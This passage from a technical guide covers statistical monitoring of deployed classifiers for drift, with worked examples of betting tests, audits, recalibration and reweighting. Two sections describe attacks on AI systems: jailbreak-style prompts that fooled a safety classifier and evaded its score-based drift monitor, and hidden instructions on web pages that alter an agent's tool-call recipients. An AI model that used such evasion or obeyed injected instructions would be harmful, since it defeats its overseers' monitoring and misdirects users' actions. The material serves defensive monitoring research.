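1. Divide one unit of money equally among three accounts, with ε set to −1, 0 and 1.
2. Before each case, take 1% of the money from every account and share it out equally among the three.
3. Multiply each account by its own f(p).
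4. Add up the accounts. The total is the evidence against exchangeability.

| p-value | Account betting on low ranks | Account not betting | Account betting on high ranks | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 0.20 | 0.33 | 0.47 | 1.00 |
| 0.7 | 0.16 | 0.33 | 0.56 | 1.05 |
| 0.9 | 0.10 | 0.33 | 0.78 | 1.21 |

The transfers in step 2 keep some money in every account, so the gambler can change sides after a shift even if one account had lost nearly everything.

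Because these bets are linear, they respond mainly to a change in the average rank. If the miss rate doubles to 20% because twice as many requests land in the top tenth of scores, while the rest stay evenly spread, the average rank rises only from 0.50 to 0.55. With a false-alarm budget of 2.5%, even the best linear bet would need about 280 labels to detect this, compared with 140 for the ideal bet on misses. The Simple Jumper would take longer still, because its bets are too large for such a small change. *Betting on Moments* (2026) uses polynomial bets instead, which can also detect changes in the spread or skewness of the ranks.

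### The wine experiment

Vovk and colleagues tried the method on a dataset of 4,898 white wines and 1,599 red wines with quality ratings. They trained models to predict the ratings of white wines, then monitored a stream of wines that either stayed white or switched to red. The score was the actual rating minus the predicted one. With a random forest (a model that averages many decision trees), wealth rose sharply soon after the switch and eventually reached about 10⁷⁰. Wealth declined when the stream stayed white.

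To measure delays, they trained each model on 1,000 white wines and ran the test on another 1,000 white wines followed by 1,000 red ones. They repeated this 1,000 times with an alarm level of 100:

| Score | Model | Median delay, in red wines | Middle half of delays |
|---|---|---|---|
| Distance to nearest training example | None | 29 | 26–32 |
| Signed error | Neural network | 55 | 44–72 |
| Signed error | Random forest | 70 | 56–87 |
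| Signed error | Support vector regression | 156 | 100–294 |
| Absolute error | Random forest | 222 | 131–538 |
| Absolute error | Support vector regression | 720 | 300–never |

The change was the same in every row, but the slowest median delay was about 25 times as long as the fastest because the scores and models differed. Among the tests that used labels, the neural network gave the quickest alarms, and its accuracy also fell most after the switch. Vovk and colleagues take this as a sign that the method works best where it is most needed. This encouraging result rests on a few models and one abrupt change.

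They propose using the test as a signal to retrain. The operator splits the training data into thirds, trains a model on each pair of thirds, and runs a test on the remaining third followed by the new cases. The operator retrains when two of the three tests reach 100. Each test has at most a 1% chance of a false alarm, so the expected number of false alarms is at most 0.03, and the chance of two or more is at most 1.5%. Users still get predictions from a model trained on all the training data.

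Like bets on misses, this test is slow to detect a shift after a long good period. Without a shift, the Simple Jumper's wealth typically falls tenfold about every 580 cases. Running it through 1,000 calibration cases would reduce its wealth about fiftyfold before deployment, but the operator can avoid this by betting only on new cases.

For longer deployments, Vovk and colleagues add restarting tests, including the Shiryaev–Roberts procedure, which sums the wealth of all the restarted gamblers instead of following the richest. When they simulated it with a target of one million cases between false alarms, the average time to an alarm was 1.1 million cases, but the middle half of the alarms came between 320,000 and 1.56 million. An operator who needs to plan ahead can instead use their fixed schedule, which sets a retraining date in advance and brings it forward only on strong evidence, with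 at most a 3% chance of doing so falsely.

### When new cases join the comparison

In one of the wine experiments, wealth stopped growing about 900 red wines after the switch. By then, the pool of earlier scores contained so many red wines that new ones no longer looked unusual. An operator who checks too late may therefore find that wealth has levelled off, even though the shift is permanent.

If we instead compare every new score with only the original calibration scores, the p-values are no longer independent, because they all depend on the same calibration draw. A gambler could then get rich from an unlucky draw without any drift, which is the same problem that made the allowance necessary.

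There are at least two ways to correct for it. *Monitoring for Shifts at Unknown Times* (2026) describes conditional conformal test martingales, which use a fixed reference set and include a penalty for the error in estimating the original distribution. *Anytime-Valid Distribution Shift Detection via Predictive Rank Martingales* (2026) instead works out the exact probability of each rank given the ranks so far. With n calibration scores and m new ones, the next score falls into a given gap between calibration scores with probability

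(1 + number of new scores already in that gap)/(n + 1 + m).

There are 100 gaps above the request classifier's threshold. If 112 of the first 1,000 new scores land above it, the fair probability that the next one will too is (100 + 112)/2,001, or 10.6%. The gambler therefore bets against odds that already account for some of the calibration luck.

### Which versions need labels

A test needs labels if its score is calculated from them, as with the score of the true category or the difference between an actual and a predicted rating. It can run without labels if its score is the distance from an input to the nearest training example or the model's highest probability. The request classifier's operator could run a test with labels on 50 requests a day and one without labels on all 500.

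Tests without labels are faster partly for this reason, but they can't detect that refunds have moved from billing to delivery. A test based on prediction errors can, and it tends not to raise an alarm when the inputs change in a way the model handles well. Vovk and colleagues consider this right because the model doesn't need retraining.

*Conformal Blindness* (2026) shows that p-values can stay uniform after a drastic change in the data, even if the score comes from full knowledge of the original distribution. Whether this endangers a miss certificate depends on the score. If the true categories' scores keep the same distribution, the same share of them falls above the threshold and the miss rate is unchanged. But if an input-based test detects no change, the miss rate could still be anything.

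Ordinary routines can also break exchangeability. If people write vaguer requests at night, the ranks rise and fall every day. Vovk and colleagues suggest adding new cases in randomly shuffled batches. The operator could therefore shuffle each day's requests before testing them, or each week's if weekends also differ. Shuffling doesn't solve every such problem. *The Premise Is the Problem* (2026) warns that when a forecasting model adapts during use, its errors and updates can make the monitor's scores depend on each other.

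### Adapting to mild shifts

*WATCH* (Prinster, Han and colleagues, 2025) tries to separate shifts that a system can adapt to from those it can't. Its example is a tool that predicts a patient's risk of sepsis. If the tool's patients become younger, its predictions should remain reliable, because the training data included many young people and their risk is easier to predict. But someone needs to intervene if the patients are much older than those in the training data, or if a new microbe is especially dangerous for children.

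An ordinary conformal p-value counts every earlier case equally. WATCH instead gives each earlier case a weight proportional to g(x)/f(x), where f(x) and g(x) are the probability densities of its input at calibration and now. Suppose 200 of the 1,000 calibration requests were short, and short requests now make up 60% of the total. Each short calibration request gets a weight of 3 and each long one a weight of 0.5. If 60 of the short requests and 39 of the long ones had scores above the threshold, the share of scores above it is

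- 99/1,000 = 9.9% without weights, and
- (60 × 3 + 39 × 0.5)/1,000 = 20% with weights.

If 20% of new requests score above the threshold, the ordinary test counts this as evidence of a change, but the weighted test counts it as normal for the new mixture.

The system would miss those 20% of requests at the old threshold. WATCH tolerates the shift only because it also uses the weights to adjust the prediction sets. An operator who keeps the old threshold therefore can't treat the absence of a WATCH alarm as evidence that the certificate still holds.

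WATCH runs two tests in parallel. The main one uses labels and starts without weights. The other looks only at the distance from each input to its nearest neighbours. When the input test finds enough evidence of a change, WATCH stops adding new cases to the calibration set and trains a classifier to tell old inputs from new ones, which gives an estimate of the weights. Together, the tests suggest a cause:

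| Input test | Main test | Suggested explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Change | No alarm | A mild input shift that the weights account for |
| Change | Alarm | Inputs too far outside the known range to adapt to |
| No change | Alarm | A changed relation between inputs and outcomes |

The refund change would fall in the last row. But if the company also launched a phone app that week, both tests could raise an alarm, and the operator might blame the app for misses that the refund change caused. Badly estimated weights can also cause an alarm. The table is a good guide to what to investigate first, but it can't establish the cause.

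In one experiment with medical-spending data, Prinster and colleagues changed the mix of people without reducing coverage below its 90% target. The ordinary test raised unnecessary alarms, while WATCH narrowed its prediction intervals, kept its coverage on target and raised no alarms on average. In another experiment, they brightened some of a classifier's input photographs. WATCH tolerated moderate brightening and raised an alarm when 70% of the images were severely brightened, but the results for each brightness level are averages of only five runs.

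They also changed the relation between inputs and outcomes in three datasets, and compared WATCH with Podkopaev and Ramdas's monitors of the miss rate. The table shows the average detection delay in cases:

| Dataset | WATCH | Miss-based test | WATCH with restarts | Miss-based test with restarts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Medical spending | 116 | 537 | 102 | 111 |
| Bicycle hire | 190 | 603 | 156 | 154 |
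| Superconductors | 173 | 803 | 143 | 193 |

Without restarts, WATCH was three to five times faster than the miss-based test. One likely reason is that WATCH uses the size of each score, while the miss-based test only records whether the score crossed the threshold. The miss-based test also had to estimate the original miss rate from separate data. With restarts, the gap nearly disappeared on two of the three datasets.

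The false-alarm guarantee also has weaknesses. It assumes that the weights are exact, and Prinster and colleagues leave the effect of estimation error to future work. Once WATCH fixes the calibration set, its p-values all depend on the same sample, so an unrepresentative sample affects them all. The first four versions of the paper also overstated the range of conditions under which weighted p-values are independent. The corrected theorem requires that each new case not depend on the order of the earlier ones. The researchers say that the correction doesn't affect their practical claims or experiments, because the covariate-shift setting they tested meets this condition.

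### Watching a safety classifier's scores

Safety classifiers judge whether prompts sent to a language model are harmful. Operators rarely learn the right answers in real time, so a test that needs only the classifier's scores would be useful. *Online Shift Detection and Conformal Adaptation for Deployed Safety Classifiers* (Leong, 2026) tests a detector that compares the most recent 100 or 200 scores with a fixed reference sample. It raises an alarm when the Kolmogorov–Smirnov distance between the two exceeds a threshold, which Leong set using 50 streams without a shift. Unlike a martingale, this detector has no guaranteed limit on false alarms when it runs indefinitely.

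Each test stream had 500 harmless prompts followed by 300 prompts of a different kind, such as paraphrased harmful requests or known attempts to get around a model's safety rules. Leong ran 800 combinations of four classifiers, five shifts, 20 random seeds and two window sizes. In 86.8% of them, the detector raised an alarm after the shift and none on a matching stream without a shift, which Leong calls control-validated detection. The mean delay in those cases was 39.7 prompts with a window of 100 and 45.6 with a window of 200.

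In the other 13.2%, the alarm came before the shift or the matching stream also set one off. The detector never failed to raise an alarm, so its weakness was false alarms. On the matching streams, the false-alarm rate ranged from 2% to 9.5%, depending on the classifier. These estimates aren't fully independent, because Leong used some of the same prompts to set the thresholds.

Leong cautions that the experiment tested whether the detector could find a constructed change in scores, not a loss of accuracy. The first part of each stream was harmless and most of the shifted prompts were harmful, so even a perfect classifier's scores would have changed. In one of the five shifts, Leong hid harmful text inside long harmless passages, but the software cut each prompt to 1,000 characters, which left only harmless text in 200 of the 300 shifted prompts. The detector still raised alarms because the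 passages' scores differed from those of the reference prompts.

A successful attack, by contrast, can go undetected. When Leong used only 22 prompts that had fooled one of the classifiers, that classifier's detector missed the change in 38 of 40 runs. The attacks had given most of the harmful prompts scores as low as those of harmless ones. The sample is tiny, but the result shows how a detector that relies on a model's scores could miss that model's most serious failures.

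Mixed traffic also caused many more false alarms. Leong set one classifier's threshold on fairly uniform harmless prompts, then tested it on a harmless mixture that included code, creative writing and long conversations. The false-alarm rate rose from 4.3% to 23.4%. Setting the threshold on a representative mixture brought the rate down to 2.6%. An operator should collect reference data from the traffic that the system will receive, including its less common kinds.

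### Alarms about harmless changes

All these methods test for changes in the data, but operators care about misses. Using simulated scores and a 5% false-alarm budget, Dubey and Huo compared their bets on misses with a conformal test martingale. They changed the scores in three ways that left every miss unchanged.

| Kolmogorov–Smirnov distance between old and new scores | Exchangeability test raised an alarm | Miss-based test raised an alarm |
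|---|---|---|
| 0.095 | 14.2% of runs | 0.3% |
| 0.225 | 96.4% | 0.3% |
| 0.425 | 96.9% | 0.3% |

The exchangeability test worked correctly, since exchangeability had failed. But an operator who withdrew the certificate after each of these alarms would have done so even though risk had not increased.

The exchangeability test didn't make up for this by detecting more of the harmful changes. When the miss rate rose from the allowed 10% to 12.3%, the miss-based test detected the change in 60% of runs and the exchangeability test in 34%. For larger increases, both detected the change in at least 97% of runs. Neither kind of test is faster for every change. WATCH detected changes faster than a miss-based test, but that test had to estimate the original miss rate, while Dubey and Huo's used the exact allowance. The two comparisons also used different bets and shifts.

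These results favour the miss-based test when labels are immediate and plentiful, but the case for testing exchangeability is stronger when labels arrive late. If labels take two weeks, even an ideal miss-based monitor needs 17 days to detect a rise to 20%. An input-based test with a delay of 29 cases, as in the wine experiment, would raise an alarm within hours at 500 requests a day. The delay could be very different for the request classifier, but even a much slower test could still give useful warning.

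Exchangeability tests can also detect a failed assumption while the measured risk still looks fine. Suppose drift gradually moves many true categories' scores to just below the threshold. The miss-based monitor raises no alarm, but another small shift of the same kind would push all these categories out of the prediction sets at once. An alarm from the exchangeability test is therefore harmless only if the drift stops there. This is why *Conformal Anomaly Detection in Python* (2026), which describes a software package that includes these tests, recommends them for checking whether the assumptions that made a calibrated model valid still hold.

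### When an alarm should end the certificate

An exchangeability alarm means the calibration data probably no longer represent the new cases. The operator can't use those data to predict the future miss rate with the same confidence, but the rate may still be within the allowance. In most cases, the operator should therefore respond to the alarm with an audit using fresh labels, and use the miss-based evidence to decide whether to end the certificate. This applies even if WATCH's tests suggest that the relation between inputs and outcomes has changed, because the change may have made outcomes easier to predict.

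The alarm should be enough to end the certificate if the operator can't check the risk in time. For example, a bank that has to wait a year to see whether borrowers repay can't wait for an audit before deciding whether a certificate based on earlier applicants still applies. The certificate should also end for any kind of case that the calibration data didn't include, such as requests about insurance, at least until the operator has labelled some. It can continue for the other cases only if the operator can reliably identify the new ones and has evidence that the risk for the rest is still within the limit.

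The operator has to decide before deployment whether an exchangeability alarm can end the certificate, because the choice affects the false-alarm budget. If an alarm at a wealth of 100 can also end the request classifier's certificate, the total budget rises from 5% to 6%. If the alarm only leads the clerk to label more requests, its false alarms create some extra work but can't end a valid certificate. The added 1% covers only chance alarms while the data are exchangeable. Harmless changes in real traffic can cause many more, so an operator who lets every alarm end the certificate should expect to lose valid certificates far more often than the budget allows.

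## Deciding what an alarm requires

If the miss rate doubles to 20%, the request classifier misses an extra 50 requests a day, and this continues after the alarm until someone intervenes. At that point the operator rarely knows the cause, and the alarm may be false. The response should therefore begin with measures that are easy to reverse:

1. Protect users with a stricter threshold, human handling or a return to an earlier version.
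2. Check the labels and the software that delivers the data.
3. Estimate the current risk from a fresh random sample.
4. Decide whether to continue, correct the threshold, recalibrate, retrain or withdraw the system.

A warning from an exchangeability test or a restarting monitor is weaker evidence of harm, so the operator can usually start at step 2.

### Protecting users at once

The quickest protection is to raise the threshold, which requires no new labels. Moving it from the 901st to the 951st smallest calibration score would have cut the calibration misses from 99 to 49. The sets can only grow, so no covered request becomes a miss. A higher threshold may remove most of the extra misses if requests have become vaguer, but almost none if refunds have moved to delivery, because delivery's score on those requests could be far above either threshold.

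Another option is to hand some requests to staff. Suppose the system misses 100 of 500 requests, or 20%. If staff take over 150 requests that include 70 of the misses, the miss rate on the rest falls to 30 in 350, or 8.6%. If those 150 include only 20 of the misses, the rate rises to 22.9%.

Operators often hand over only the cases where the model has low confidence, but this can miss unfamiliar cases. In *VX-One*, Santillana (2026) trained small neural networks to recognise attacks in network traffic, leaving out one type of attack each time. The networks abstained whenever their highest probability was below 0.99. They abstained on an average of 97.3% of the traffic from the omitted attack in one dataset, but on only 17.8% in another, because they were confidently wrong about the rest. Until the cause of the alarm is clear, it is safer to hand over every request of an affected kind, or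 all requests if staff can manage them.

Going back to an earlier version helps if a system change caused the problem. The operator has to restore the old threshold together with the old model, prompt and documents. The old certificate then applies again, provided the requests haven't changed in the meantime.

While any of these measures is in place, the clerk's records should include the true category's score, not just whether the set contained it. The operator can then calculate the miss rate at any threshold, including the old and protective ones.

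### Checking the labels and the pipeline

The operator can check the system by rescoring the 1,000 stored calibration requests, as it would after a model update. If the software always gives the same output for the same input, any difference from the stored scores means something in the system has changed. If the scores all match, the cause is more likely to be the new requests, their labels or the way they reach the system. For example, a web form that has started to cut off long messages would not affect the stored requests.

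A second person should check the labels by relabelling the whole recent sample, covered requests as well as misses, without seeing the first labels or the system's answers. Suppose the clerk found 30 misses in 150 requests, which brought the betting monitor's wealth to 54. If the second person rechecks only the misses and finds that 10 were labelling errors, the miss rate seems to be 20 in 150, or 13.3%. But if 6 of the 120 covered requests were really misses, the correct rate is 26 in 150, or 17.3%.

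The operator can then recompute the wealth from the corrected labels, using the same bets. With 26 misses, wealth ends at about 5, so the evidence no longer justifies an alarm. If only the misses had been corrected, wealth would have ended at about 0.1, which looks like strong evidence that all is well. A miss rate of 17.3% is still worrying, so the operator should go ahead with the audit.

Formatting errors alone can corrupt labels. While preparing the network data, Santillana found damaged characters in the names of some attacks and one attack type listed in both singular and plural. Without repairs, the software would have silently treated those cases as unknown. In the request classifier, a renamed category could make every request in it look like a miss.

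A change in the right answer doesn't count as a labelling error. If the company has moved refunds to delivery, a clerk who labels them as delivery is correct, and the calibration labels are out of date.

### Auditing the current risk

After an alarm, the operator should estimate the risk from a new random sample of requests received since the problem appeared to begin. The labels that led to the alarm tend to overstate the miss rate because the monitor stops when misses have been unusually frequent, and the average since launch understates it because it includes the period before the problem. If the operator fixes the sample size in advance and analyses the sample only once, an ordinary binomial confidence interval is valid.

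Suppose the risk limit, r_max, is 15%, and the audit covers 200 requests:

| Misses in the audit | 95% interval for the miss rate | Conclusion |
|---|---|---|
| 18 | 5% to 13.9% | Below the limit |
| 26 | 9% to 18% | Unclear |
| 40 | 14.7% to 26% | Above the allowance, and probably above the limit |

After an alarm, the operator should remove the protective measures only when an upper bound on the risk is below the limit, which is evidence that the risk is acceptable. With 26 misses, they should keep the protection and label more requests, dividing the error probability between the two audits.

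Even the first result doesn't restore the old certificate, because 13.9% is above the allowance of 11.9%. But 13.9% is a valid upper bound for the period the operator sampled, and good enough for continued use if the operator monitors against the 15% limit.

The audit and the checks before it determine the remaining choice:

| Response | Evidence that justifies it |
|---|---|
| Continue with the old threshold | The audit's upper bound is below the risk limit. |
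| Correct the threshold using existing labels | The risk is too high, but only the mixture of requests has changed, and the calibration data include enough of each kind. |
| Recalibrate | The risk is too high, and a new threshold would reduce it while keeping the sets small enough to use. |
| Retrain | A new threshold would make the sets too large, and labelled examples are available from which the model could learn the new cases. |
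| Withdraw the system | The risk is above the limit or unknown, and the operator can't reduce it in time with larger sets or human handling. |

The operator can correct the threshold by reweighting the old labels or adjusting it as outcomes arrive. WATCH's pair of tests can suggest whether only the inputs have changed, but the operator should check the result against the audit before relying on it.

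### A new threshold or a new model

A new threshold can restore the target miss rate for almost any model, but it can't improve the model's ability to separate right answers from wrong ones. If the scores had nothing to do with the truth, prediction sets with 90% coverage would have to include about 90% of the categories, which would make them useless.

The audit can show how close the system is to this point. The operator finds the threshold at which 10% of the audited requests would be misses, then computes the average number of categories returned at that threshold. If there are 12 categories and the average rises from two to three, recalibration is probably enough, but if it rises to ten, the model needs retraining. The 200 audited requests are too few for a good new certificate, but they are enough to distinguish these cases.

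A new threshold would probably not fix the refund change. Because the classifier misses every refund request after the move to delivery, the miss rate would be 12% even if it covered all the others. To reach 10%, the threshold would have to be high enough to include delivery for some refund requests, and at that level most other requests might get nearly every category. The operator would do better to correct the categories of old refund requests and retrain on them, or to add a rule that always includes delivery for refunds. Either change affects the scores, so the operator would need a new threshold afterwards.

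Santillana measured what refitting can and can't repair. The model estimated the probability that each network connection was an attack. Santillana tested it on two successive periods of traffic, one with attacks that flood a server and one with port scans, which probe a machine for ways in and were absent from the training data. AUROC measures discrimination as the probability that a random attack gets a higher score than a random harmless connection, where 0.5 is no better than guessing.

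| | Flood attacks | Port scans |
|---|---|---|
| AUROC | 0.99 | 0.56 |
| Calibration error before refitting | 0.127 | 0.553 |
| Refitted on earlier validation data | 0.087 | 0.549 |
| Refitted on labels from the previous period | – | 0.526 |
| Refitted on labels from the same period | 0.029 | 0.445 |

Refitting cut the error from 0.127 to 0.029 for flood attacks, but only from 0.553 to 0.526 for port scans. This comparison exaggerates the difference, because the flood-attack refit used labels from the period under test, which an operator wouldn't have in time. When both refits used the same kind of data, the error still fell proportionally much more for flood attacks.

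These figures are errors in predicted probabilities, not conformal miss rates. Within groups of connections with similar confidence, they measure the gap between the share that the model calls attacks and the share that are attacks. Santillana acknowledges that this isn't the standard definition of calibration error. Attacks made up 55.5% of the port-scan period, so an error of 0.553 is almost exactly what the model would get by calling everything harmless. An error of 0.445 is what it would get by calling everything an attack.

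By the standard definition, refitting could have brought the calibration error to zero by giving every connection a probability of 55.5%, but those probabilities would have been useless for finding attacks.

Retraining, by contrast, improved the model's ranking of port scans but not its calibration. Santillana continued training the model on the original data plus 138,000 labelled connections from the flood period. AUROC on the port scans rose from 0.56 to 0.80 after one pass through the data and 0.84 after two, then fell to 0.76 after four. The calibration error stayed at 0.554, so the retrained model still needed refitting. With labels from the port-scan period, the lowest error rate that refitting could achieve was 26% for the old model and 16% for the model retrained for two passes.

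Adding labelled examples of the new attack to the training data helped even more. In a separate experiment, Santillana did this for port scans and similar probing, and AUROC rose from 0.43 to 0.99. This suggests that the model mainly lacked examples, although Santillana argues elsewhere that such scans can't be recognised from individual connections. Both retraining results come from one dataset, so the size of the improvement may not carry over to other systems.

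### Requiring proof of safety at every step

*Drift-to-Action Controllers* proposes a system called Drift2Act that automates much of this response. It requires evidence that the risk is acceptable at all times, and not only after an alarm:

1. Compare recent inputs with a reference sample and estimate which kind of drift is most likely.
2. Buy labels for a random sample of recent cases: 8 in quiet periods, 32 when there are signs of drift and 64 when the system may be unsafe.
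3. Calculate an upper bound on the average loss over a recent window.
4. If the bound is at or below the limit, choose among cheap actions: do nothing, rescale the model's probabilities, adapt the model slightly or buy more labels.
5. If the bound is above the limit, hand cases to people and schedule a rollback or retraining.

When there are too few labels, an ordinary monitor raises no alarm, whereas Drift2Act stops normal operation, which is safer but more disruptive. If the request classifier's miss rate were 10%, even a single check would need about 200 labels to bring the upper bound on that rate down to the 15% limit.

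The researchers tested Drift2Act on streams of images with a risk limit of 20% and labels that arrived 50 steps late. They assigned each action a cost, such as 0.05 for a label, 1.5 for a rollback and 12 for retraining. These are the results for tissue images from several hospitals:

| Method | Total cost | Steps above the limit | Steps to recover |
|---|---|---|---|
| Raise alarms only | 3.2 | 46 | 210 |
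| Adapt continuously | 58.0 | 3 | 74 |
| Retrain on a schedule | 41.5 | 9 | 96 |
| Drift2Act without the upper bound | 18.7 | 7 | 98 |
| Drift2Act | 24.6 | 0 | 62 |

On a second stream, which moved between image styles such as sketches and paintings, the upper bound reduced the number of steps above the limit from 11 to 1. On the hospital images, recovery took 54 steps with immediate labels and 78 with a label delay of 100.

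The numbers are hard to trust, however. The paper defines recovery time as the number of steps until the risk first returns to the limit, so a recovery time of 62 means at least 62 steps above the limit, yet the same row reports none. The formula for the upper bound doesn't fit the results either. With n labels and error probability δ, the bound is

error rate in the sample + √(ln(π²n²/(6δ))/(2n)).

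For 64 labels and δ = 0.05, the second term is 0.30, so the bound would be above the 20% limit even if the sample contained no errors. Even with no errors, the bound would need more than 170 labels to fall below the limit, and more still once the method divides δ among all the time steps. A system with the published settings would never have left its emergency mode, so the experiments must have used different settings. The experiments illustrate a sensible rule but provide little evidence of how well it works.

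The anytime guarantee also covers only averages over past cases. With 95% probability, the bound is valid for every window at once, however often the operator checks, but each window covers 1,024 cases and ends 50 cases before the present. Suppose the error rate jumps from 5% to 50%. The window's average doesn't pass 20% until the window contains 342 new cases, which is 392 cases after the jump. By then, the system has made about 196 errors, even if the guarantee has held throughout and the bound exactly matches the window's average.

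Retraining can also make the bound too optimistic about the next case, even when the bound is valid for the window. The researchers apply the current model to every case in the window, including any whose labels they have just used to retrain it, and the model is likely to do better on those cases than on new ones. An operator can avoid this problem by keeping the audit labels out of training.

### Recalibrating before the threshold fails

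An operator who can measure the shift might be able to recalibrate before the risk becomes too high. *Beyond Aggregate Risk* (Rahman, Rahman and colleagues, 2026) provides a test of this idea using language models that act through tool calls, which are structured commands such as "send an email" with fields for the recipient and the text. A malicious web page might contain hidden instructions that change the recipient. A detector scores how strongly untrusted text seems to have influenced each field, and the system allows the field if its score is at or below a threshold. A loss occurs when the system allows a field that an attacker has changed.

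They set a separate threshold for each field role, such as recipient or content, for the same reason that the request classifier may need separate thresholds for different languages. Fields that determine where an action goes made up about 12% of all fields. If every violation occurred in those fields, a 1% limit on the overall violation rate would allow a rate of about 8% among them.

Separate thresholds often still met the risk limit after a shift, without recalibration. In tests on new models and attacks with a 2% limit, the old thresholds met it in all eight conditions. After recalibration on data from the new conditions, they met it 97.5% of the time. Recalibration restored the formal guarantee but didn't improve the measured result, probably because the old thresholds were stricter than necessary.

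In another experiment, Rahman and colleagues gradually added noise to the detector. The risk at the fixed thresholds passed 2% when the total variation distance from the calibration data reached about 0.41. With repeated recalibration, the risk stayed between 0.1% and 0.5% at all nine noise levels. This suggests keeping the old threshold while the distance is well below 0.41 and recalibrating as it approaches that point.

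The 0.41 figure applies only to this kind of noise. The general bound on the new risk is the old risk plus the distance, so if the old risk were zero, another kind of shift could raise it to 2% at a distance of 0.02. An operator could look for the crossing point for a different system by simulating likely shifts, but real drift may take another form.

The distance is also hard to estimate, and estimates tend to be too low, which is the dangerous direction. A common approach is to train a classifier to tell old cases from new ones. As Santillana explains, the total variation distance equals 1 − 2b, where b is the average error rate of the best possible classifier on the two groups. A real classifier may do worse, so its error rate gives only a lower bound on the distance. If it is wrong 35% of the time, the distance is at least 0.30 but could be 0.45, which is past the crossing point. For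 a set of malware data, Santillana could establish only that the distance was at least 0.15 to 0.24, depending on the week.

An operator with labels could estimate the distance between the old and new scores of true categories. But the decision depends on the miss rate, which the operator could estimate directly from the same labels. The crossover rule is therefore most useful as a reason to start an audit when labels are scarce. A large measured distance justifies buying labels, though they may still be needed when the distance is small.

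Recalibration can also disrupt many harmless fields if the detector has stopped working. When Rahman and colleagues removed the attacker's exact wording from the text available to the detector, its AUROC fell to 0.39. Recalibrated thresholds kept the risk below 0.1%, but only by blocking or changing 84% of harmless fields. A better detector, with an AUROC of 0.70, reduced that share to 64%, so here, as with the port scans, the system needed a better model more than a new threshold.

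### The cost of waiting

If recalibration is the right choice, the operator has to decide how quickly to collect the labels. Suppose a new certificate needs 1,000 labels. The clerk's usual 50 a day will provide them in 20 days with no extra work. Two more people could instead label 1,000 recent requests in three days. If each label takes three minutes, this would take 50 hours of work.

Suppose each miss costs staff 15 minutes, and recalibration brings the miss rate back to 10%. The excess misses per day are 500 × (p − 0.10), where p is the current miss rate. The total costs are then as follows:

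| Current miss rate | Excess misses a day | Cost of waiting 20 days | Cost of labelling in three days |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 50 | 250 hours | 88 hours |
| 16% | 30 | 150 hours | 73 hours |
| 13% | 15 | 75 hours | 61 hours |
| 12% | 10 | 50 hours | 58 hours |

The last column includes the misses that occur during the three days. Faster labelling is the better choice if the miss rate is above about 12.4%. The audit doesn't have to be precise to settle this. It found 40 misses in 200, and even the lower end of the interval, 14.7%, is above that threshold. The audit takes 10 hours of work but saves the 50 hours of labelling if the alarm is false.

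The calculation assumes that the shift will last. If the miss rate is 20% because of a sale that ends in four days, a new threshold ready after three days prevents only one day of excess misses, which saves 12.5 hours but takes 50 hours of labelling. A temporary protective threshold would be better. If its larger sets take staff an extra 30 seconds per request, they add about four hours of work a day and could save up to 12.5. At a miss rate of 13%, they would add slightly more work than they save.

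These comparisons apply only if the risk is below r_max. Above that limit, the operator has already decided that no benefit justifies the misses, so the protective measures have to stay in place until the new threshold is ready.

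## Correcting the threshold without a new certificate

A new certificate for the request classifier requires 1,000 fresh labels. Until those are available, the operator may be able to correct the threshold by reweighting the old calibration cases or by adjusting the threshold whenever the clerk establishes an outcome. Both methods give a weaker guarantee than the original, which was that one fixed threshold misses at most 11.9% of requests, with 97.5% confidence.

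### Reweighting old cases after an input shift

Suppose that the mixture of requests has changed but the relation between requests and true categories hasn't. Let f(x) and g(x) again be the probability densities of inputs at calibration and now, and p(y|x) the unchanged relation. The risk on new requests is

∫∫ L(x, y) p(y|x) g(x) dy dx = ∫∫ [g(x)/f(x)] L(x, y) p(y|x) f(x) dy dx.

The right-hand side is an average over the old distribution that weights each case by the likelihood ratio w(x) = g(x)/f(x). The operator can use these weights to estimate the new risk from old labels, provided the calibration data include every kind of request that now occurs. If f(x) was zero for insurance requests, the old data contain none to reweight.

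To set a threshold, the operator also has to allow for the new request, whose outcome is unknown. The rule is to deploy the smallest threshold at which

(weight of the calibration misses + weight of the new request) ≤ α × (weight of all calibration cases + weight of the new request).

When every weight is 1, this is the ordinary rule, which allows 99 misses in 1,000. In the earlier example, short requests rose to 60% of the total, so each of the 200 short calibration requests has a weight of 3 and each of the 800 long ones has a weight of 0.5. The misses at the old threshold then have a total weight of 199.5 out of 1,000. The operator has to raise the threshold until that total is at most 97.3 if the new request is short, or 99.55 if it is long. Using the stricter limit for both gives a single threshold.

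If the weights are exact, the miss rate on the new mixture still averages at most 10% over many calibration draws. Ryan Tibshirani and colleagues proved this in 2019, and *Conformal Risk Control* extended the result to other losses.

### Effective sample size

Uneven weights make the calibration set less informative, because a few heavy cases can dominate the result. The effective sample size measures the loss:

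n_eff = (sum of the weights)² / (sum of the squared weights).

Five cases with weights of 5, 2, 1, 1 and 1 have a total weight of 10 and a sum of squares of 32, so n_eff is 100/32, or about 3.1, which is equivalent to roughly three equally weighted cases. For the request classifier, the sum of squares is 200 × 9 + 800 × 0.25 = 2,000, and n_eff is 1,000²/2,000 = 500, so the shift has halved the effective size of the calibration set.

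The allowance no longer holds, because the Beta formula assumes equal weights. Treating the data as 500 equally weighted cases would give a rough estimate of nearly 13% instead of 11.9%. This estimate is too optimistic if the misses are concentrated among the heavily weighted cases, as they are here. If the system missed 15% of short requests and 2.5% of long ones at the new threshold, the calibration set would be equivalent to fewer than 400 equally weighted cases.

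Lou and Luo (2026), in *Weighted Bayesian Conformal Prediction*, offer a partial replacement for the allowance:

1. Draw a random number from an exponential distribution for each calibration case and for the new case.
2. Multiply each case's weight by its random number.
3. Find the smallest threshold at which the resulting weighted miss rate is at most α, counting the new case as a miss.
4. Repeat this many times, and deploy a threshold high enough for, say, 97.5% of the draws.

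They never go below the ordinary weighted threshold, so the average guarantee still holds. The 97.5% is a Bayesian probability that depends on the weights being right.

### Errors in estimated weights

In practice, nobody gives the operator f and g. Lou and Luo bound the damage from estimating them. For the miss loss, with high probability over the calibration draw,

miss rate ≤ α + (weight error × variation in risk) + change in the relation + sampling error.

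The weight error is the average absolute difference between estimated and true weights over the calibration inputs. The variation in risk is half the largest gap between the miss rates of any two kinds of input at the same threshold. Suppose the operator believes short requests make up 50% of the total when they make up 60%. The estimated weights are 2.5 and 0.625 instead of 3 and 0.5, so the weight error is 0.2 × 0.5 + 0.8 × 0.125 = 0.2. If the system misses 15% of short requests and 2.5% of long ones, the variation in risk is 0.0625. The product of the two is 0.0125, which is the difference between the 8.75% miss rate the operator would expect and the 10% they would get.

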